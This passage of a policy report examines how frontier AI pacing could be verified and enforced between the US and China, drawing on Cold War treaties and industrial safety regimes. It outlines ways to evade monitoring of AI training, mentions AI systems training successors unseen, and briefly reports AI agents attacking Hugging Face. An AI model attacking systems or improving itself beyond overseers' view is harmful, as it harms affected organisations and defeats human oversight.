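Cold War treaties did not depend on trust either. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

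One of the two agreements reached in 1972 through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could count. It did not limit the warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both the United States and the Soviet Union added more. The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both it and the launcher freeze pushed the competition towards whatever the other side could not observe.

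An AI agreement would face the same problem:

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can observe | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Divide the work among smaller sites |
| Advanced chips | Output of a few factories, and legal sales | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make them secretly |
| Size of training runs | Little without access to the data centre | Disguise training as ordinary use |
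| Dangerous capabilities | Test results, if the developer hands over the model | Hide the best model |
| Speed of self-improvement | Almost nothing from a distance | Continue the research inside the company |

Training runs are easier to limit than they first appear, because a large one needs many chips for a long time. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips about 290 days. If inspectors knew where nearly all advanced chips were, a country would struggle to hide a run of that size. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres or install monitoring equipment to see what the chips were doing.

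Self-improvement is much harder to verify. Amodei offers SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on it, but The New Indian Express replies that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A country could also obey a strict limit on chips while its AI systems found ways to train better models with the chips it had, much as the superpowers obeyed SALT while adding warheads to their missiles.

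Embedded evaluators could see much more, but each country would have to let reviewers trusted by the other into its most valuable companies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar under a 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Each stationed inspectors permanently outside a missile factory in the other country. But those inspectors were checking for large missiles leaving through a gate, while an AI inspector would need to see research that a rival could copy.

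Verification can be useful even when it is slow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that pacing can sometimes survive a long delay in detecting a secret race. Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The most detailed plans therefore begin with things that are easier to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Their plan centres on verification because the two sides don't trust each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a smaller step, in which the two governments would use their existing talks to write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. That would let them develop the equipment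 and procedures before deciding whether to accept a limit.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The talks IFP has in mind began with Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical, though the Americans write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese write "AI".

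On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel could help prevent such misunderstandings without limiting either country's developers. If American agents attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt explanation might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow did not restrict either side's weapons, but they agreed to set it up less than two months before they signed the test ban.

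The meeting in Shenzhen nine days later produced one more specific promise. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is nearly impossible to verify, because satellites cannot detect whether a person approved an attack. It may still last, since neither leader wants a machine to start a war.

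BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it doesn't specify them, and the other accounts of the meeting don't mention them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit. By the start of December, the two governments had announced no limit on training, chips or self-improvement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

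Xi has not endorsed pacing, but his call for coordination to keep AI under human control is compatible with it. Some Chinese academics are suspicious of the American companies that propose it. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by a research centre at Fudan University, points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Chinese officials also have a simpler reason to be wary, since Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States restricts its access to chips.

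### A pact without the two leaders

Before the United Nations meeting in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI without waiting for the United States or China. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that neither country endorsed the idea. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, didn't endorse it either and instead offered Britain as an "honest broker".

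On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, warning that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

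These guardrails would make developers easier to monitor but would not limit how fast they work. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The length of tasks AI can complete would more than triple before the summit, even at the slower rate METR measured up to early 2025.

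The compact could still prepare for a stricter agreement. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and common standards for testing and reporting would give their inspectors something to check against. But a country without a leading developer can't slow AI development by signing, so the compact would depend on those two governments, which declined to endorse binding rules in September.

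### Democracies as treaty partners

If the United States signed an agreement to limit AI, China would have to decide whether to trust it to keep the agreement. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which can be impossible to get. President Carter signed the second SALT treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making agreements on their own authority, but their successors can cancel those agreements just as easily. Trump, who is due to leave office in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

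Research on military alliances has reached conflicting conclusions about whether democracies keep their word. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to help an ally at war. But in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a new leader with different supporters took power, while democracies did not. Neither finding applies directly to an AI agreement, which would require countries to hold back rather than to fight.

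Democracies seem less able to cheat in secret. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated it, denied the violation for years after American satellites found the site in 1983, and admitted it in 1989. The United States withdrew from the treaty openly in 2002, after giving six months' notice. An open withdrawal still ends the agreement, but it gives the other side time to respond.

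China can learn a great deal about American AI developers from newspapers, lawsuits, company whistleblowers and METR's reports. The United States has far fewer ways to learn what Chinese developers are doing, so it would need more inspections to be equally confident. A secret American national project would remove much of this openness, and China would have one less reason to believe an American promise.

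A domestic law would make the promise even more believable. The federal government has no general power to limit the pace of its own developers, so it can't yet guarantee that they would obey a treaty, whereas China's government could probably make its companies comply if it chose to. An American law that provided for inspectors and the power to block models would let the government make that guarantee. The law could set a modest limit at first and tighten it only if China accepted comparable limits and let outsiders check them, which would reassure Congress that the United States was not restraining itself alone.

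## What other dangerous technologies show

Nobody has tried any of the four answers on frontier AI for long enough to measure the result. But companies and governments have tried versions of all four on older dangers, including steam boilers, toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and biological weapons, and figures on the results exist for some of them.

### Insurers who inspected boilers

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to a company history published by Munich Re, a reinsurer. Many factory owners assumed their boilers would explode and they would lose a worker or two. In 1857, a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began meeting to discuss steam power, and spent much of their time discussing how to combine insurance with inspection. Some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company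 in 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

One February early in its history, the company examined 332 boilers and tested 18 of them with water pressure, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Sediment and loose scale alone accounted for 26,808 of the problems inspectors found in 1915. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written for actuaries, reports that inspection reduced the share of premiums insurers paid out in claims. It also warns that insurers who tried to save money on inspections risked a large increase in claims.

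This evidence comes from the insurance trade and covers only insured boilers. Hartford recorded at least 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, or about 250 a year, compared with about 90 a year in the 1850s. There were far more boilers by then, so each one may well have been safer, but insurance had not solved the problem nationally. Massachusetts adopted the first statewide boiler code in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people.

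Boiler insurers could also learn from experience much faster than insurers of AI catastrophes could. An insurer that covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 0.5% chance of exploding in a year, will see about 50 explosions a year and can soon tell whether its inspections work. If five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, their insurer can expect to wait about 20 years for the first one.

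### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

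The practices required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but in the programme's first decade it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

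King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting more poisonous chemicals more heavily. They compared each facility's emissions with what would be expected for its size and part of the industry.

Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't. They also improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of the industry. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly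 more slowly.

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could have pointed to impressive progress since joining Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows how little of that progress was due to the program. AI developers' voluntary commitments will be hard to judge because almost every leading developer has made some, which leaves few developers without commitments for comparison.

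King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could see which companies belonged but not how hard each was trying, so a heavy polluter could join and look like the other members. Barnett and King later found that the programme reduced the harm that trouble at one participant did to the rest of the industry. The programme may have done more to protect the industry's reputation than the public.

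The programme changed after these findings. In 2002, the industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had modernised the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Responsible Care may also have influenced the law, or at least anticipated it. Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies* that it had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress later added to the Clean Air Act.

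### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

American nuclear companies made a much stronger agreement. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards higher than the law required and check that members met them.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. By its account, a team of about 20 people inspects each plant for two weeks every two years. Some are permanent staff and others are on loan from other companies, but none may come from the company under inspection. INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. At an annual conference, INPO's president reveals the grades to all the chief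 executives in a private room, and any executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain why on the spot.

The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good grades, and would probably stop covering a company that left INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, backs up INPO. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. When the owner failed to fix them, INPO kept pressing, and the NRC ordered the plant to close. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs. In 1991, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

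Responsible Care had no comparable inspections, no financial penalty and no regulator ready to act on its findings. King and Lenox add that INPO had fewer members and that regulation protected them from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. Antitrust law also made it harder for the chemical association to punish its members.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. According to a presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output. INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) uses a slightly different measure and reports that the median plant was available to produce more than 93% by the end of 2024. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners later had more to gain from keeping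 their plants running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. Reliability is also only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare to measure that risk from one country's record.

INPO may now be losing the advantage of industry-wide membership. Every American company with an operating nuclear plant belongs to it, but several startups designing new reactors are reluctant to join. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although others said they might. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

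An AI version of INPO would face more competition between its members. A power company that shuts down a reactor for repairs doesn't usually lose its customers to a rival with a better reactor, but an AI developer that pauses may lose its customers within weeks. An AI version of INPO would also need a much larger staff than AI evaluators have now. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and it paid salaries that matched the industry's. The six METR employees at Anthropic are about a third of the size of one INPO inspection team.

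### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. One country's CFCs would harm everyone, so each country had a reason to let others cut their use.

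Democratic institutions helped restrict CFCs in several ways. The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1984, an environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to go further, and a settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline. That September, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened the treaty to end nearly all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

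DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed tighter rules for years. It and other American producers changed their position in 1986, partly because they expected new American rules and did not want to face them when their European rivals didn't. They could also make substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them until governments restricted CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it stood to lose little from a worldwide limit, which would create a market for its substitutes.

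The treaty also gave countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them or importing products containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying outside, but each member's trade ban reduces that gain by 0.1. The country then does better by joining only if there are more than 30 members. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that trade restrictions helped the treaty in this way, making each country more willing to join as others did. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries received money and an extra ten years to comply.

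World production of CFCs fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010, and every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty also survived at least one serious violation. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

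The ozone problem was easier than the AI problem in important ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and give it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts. The United States therefore had reason to act alone and was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thought AI was this dangerous would also have reason to slow down alone, but few seem to think so. DuPont could also sell a substitute that did the same job as CFCs, whereas an AI developer has no safer product that would earn as much as its most capable model. Finally, anyone can measure CFCs in the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

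Trade measures could still help an AI agreement, perhaps by denying advanced chips to countries that stayed out. They would work best against smaller countries after the United States and China had joined. They could not easily force either of those two to join, because each is large enough to retaliate severely.

### Two Soviet secrets

The Soviet Union had no competing reactor companies, and a small group of ministries controlled the design, construction and operation of its nuclear plants. Its RBMK reactors had a dangerous flaw. The control rods that slowed the reaction had graphite sections at the end, so inserting the rods from their highest position could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers observed this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers knew about it, but the operators at Chernobyl did not receive a proper warning.

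On 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl operators shut down their reactor after a badly run test had left it unstable, and its power surged. The explosions and radiation killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Soviet officials announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. They first blamed the operators, but in 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share what earlier incidents had shown.

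American companies also failed to share warnings. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and confused its operators. The reactor's manufacturer did not pass on an engineer's warning in time, and 18 months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and confused the operators there. After Three Mile Island, however, a public commission investigated, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began routinely passing such lessons from plant to plant. In the Soviet Union, a 1975 accident near Leningrad had revealed problems with an RBMK reactor, but officials kept the details secret, and no newspaper, court or rival company could make them public.

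The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clearer case of deliberate deception. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and promised never to develop or keep such weapons. It then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to be doing civilian research.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Some Soviet scientists said they had believed the United States was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention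 too. If they did, the Soviet state was still racing despite having complete control of its own programme, against a rival that had publicly ended its programme in 1969.

Both cases come from a dictatorship, so they could be evidence against secrecy and unaccountable power more than against centralisation. The US Navy, which is also highly centralised, has done much better. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a safety system called SUBSAFE within 54 days. It has never lost a submarine certified under that system.

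SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that everyone follows the rules. A national AI project could copy this structure. But the Navy was trying to prevent accidents that would kill its own sailors, and Congress and the press could find out when a submarine sank. They might not find out about an accident in a secret AI project.

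### What democracies promise and what they do

Individual cases can't show whether democracies generally deal better with shared dangers. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared the climate policies of 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They measured each country's commitments by whether and how quickly it ratified the two main climate treaties, and whether it submitted reports and paid its contributions on time. They measured results by its carbon dioxide emissions. They also accounted for factors such as income and trade.

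More democratic countries made stronger commitments. The difference in democracy between China and Canada was associated with a rise of about 0.19 on a commitment scale from 0 to 1. The results for emissions were mixed:

| What Bättig and Bernauer measured | How more democratic countries did |
|---|---|
| Political commitments | Clearly better |
| Level of emissions per person | Slightly better |
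| Growth of emissions per person | No clear difference |
| Emissions compared with those expected at the country's income | Worse, though the authors call this model somewhat problematic |

Democracies had particular trouble with transport emissions, perhaps because voters dislike limits on how they travel. The data end in 2004, before the Kyoto Protocol came into force. It was the first treaty to set binding targets for emissions, so later years might look better. Democracies also differ a great deal from one another, and *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2020) points out that much of this variation is unexplained.

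Many of the same democracies that struggled to cut carbon dioxide had nearly eliminated CFCs by 1996. Their institutions had not changed much, so the outcomes probably differed because the problems did. A few companies made CFCs and could sell something else, while almost everyone burned fossil fuels. Bättig and Bernauer mention the ozone agreements as a case where "green and greedy" coalitions of environmentalists and businesses helped governments cooperate. Frontier AI has few producers, like CFCs, but its uses are spreading through the whole economy, as fossil fuels did. So a limit on AI may be easier to pass before most businesses depend on frequent improvements to it.

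### Rules that follow disasters

Boiler insurance, Responsible Care, INPO and SUBSAFE all followed disasters. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone, citing Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis. It expects serious global rules for AI to become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore.

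The Montreal treaty is a partial exception. Governments signed it after the 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had alarmed the public, but before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Biologists acted even earlier on genetic engineering. In 1974, they paused some experiments until they could agree on precautions, and the US government issued safety guidelines two years later, though no disaster had occurred.

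We can't tell from these examples how often good rules come only after a disaster. People remember disasters and the reforms that followed them, and pay less attention to rules that prevented a disaster. A fair count would have to start with a list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to their accidents.

Disasters don't guarantee good rules. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Congress passed a new law on oil pollution and the industry promised to fund better spill response. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the commission that investigated found that those promises had been "soon forgotten as memories dimmed", and that too little effort had gone into applying the lessons of 1989 to deepwater drilling. Chatham House concludes that the quality of the rules after a crisis depends heavily on the preparations made before it.

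Whether AI developers and governments can learn from disasters depends partly on how large the first ones are. Suppose society can recover from nine in ten serious AI accidents. Then there is a 90% chance that people can recover from the first accident and learn from it. But if governments act only after three accidents, the chance that society can recover from all three is 73%. If society can recover from only half of serious accidents, that chance is 12.5%.

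The attack on Hugging Face was a limited accident that led to pauses. Within about three months, Anthropic had let evaluators in and six companies had signed the White House Accord. That was faster than the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island, but no new American law limiting frontier development had followed by the start of December. Lessons about AI may also go out of date faster, because the next model may fail in a different way, whereas an improvement to a reactor can remain useful for the 40 years or more that the plant operates.

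### What the successes had in common

The cases differ most clearly in who checked whether people kept the rules, and what happened to those who didn't:

| Case | Who checked | Cost of breaking the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler insurance | The insurer's inspectors | Higher premiums or no cover | Fewer claims on insured boilers |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The companies themselves | None in practice | Members improved no faster than non-members |
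| INPO | Teams from outside the company | Pressure from rivals, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Much more reliable plants |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, and scientists measuring the air | Loss of trade for countries outside | CFC production almost ended |
| Soviet reactors | Officials with little independence | Little for the designers | Chernobyl |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nobody outside | None | A secret programme |
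| SUBSAFE | A separate safety authority | No certification | No certified submarine lost |

In each of the four successes, someone with the necessary expertise and some independence could check the work, and failing the check brought serious penalties. None of the three failures had both. Careful participants in the successes also had little to fear from careless rivals. Nuclear companies faced limited competition, the Navy faced none, the Montreal treaty restricted DuPont's competitors as well, and a factory owner with a safe boiler did not lose customers because of it. AI developers could face inspections and penalties fairly quickly, but protecting careful developers from careless rivals would take a rule that covered nearly every developer.

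Government power also supported most of these successes. The NRC could close a plant, the Navy was part of the government, and countries enforced the Montreal Protocol through their own laws. Boiler insurance began privately, but it did not protect everyone until states added their own rules.

Seven selected cases are weak evidence for any of these conditions. Suppose a condition unrelated to success is present in four of the seven. The chance that those four are exactly the successes is only 1 in 35. But someone who considers ten such conditions, all independent, has about a 25% chance of finding at least one that matches perfectly, and there are far more than ten to choose from. The conditions also tend to appear together, so the cases can't show which one mattered most.

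The two-firm example and King and Lenox's study both strengthen the table's case for independent checks backed by penalties. The example gives a reason to expect such checks to work, and the study could compare members with non-members. The evidence that they would work for pacing is much weaker, because none of the four successes required competing companies to delay improvements to their most valuable products.
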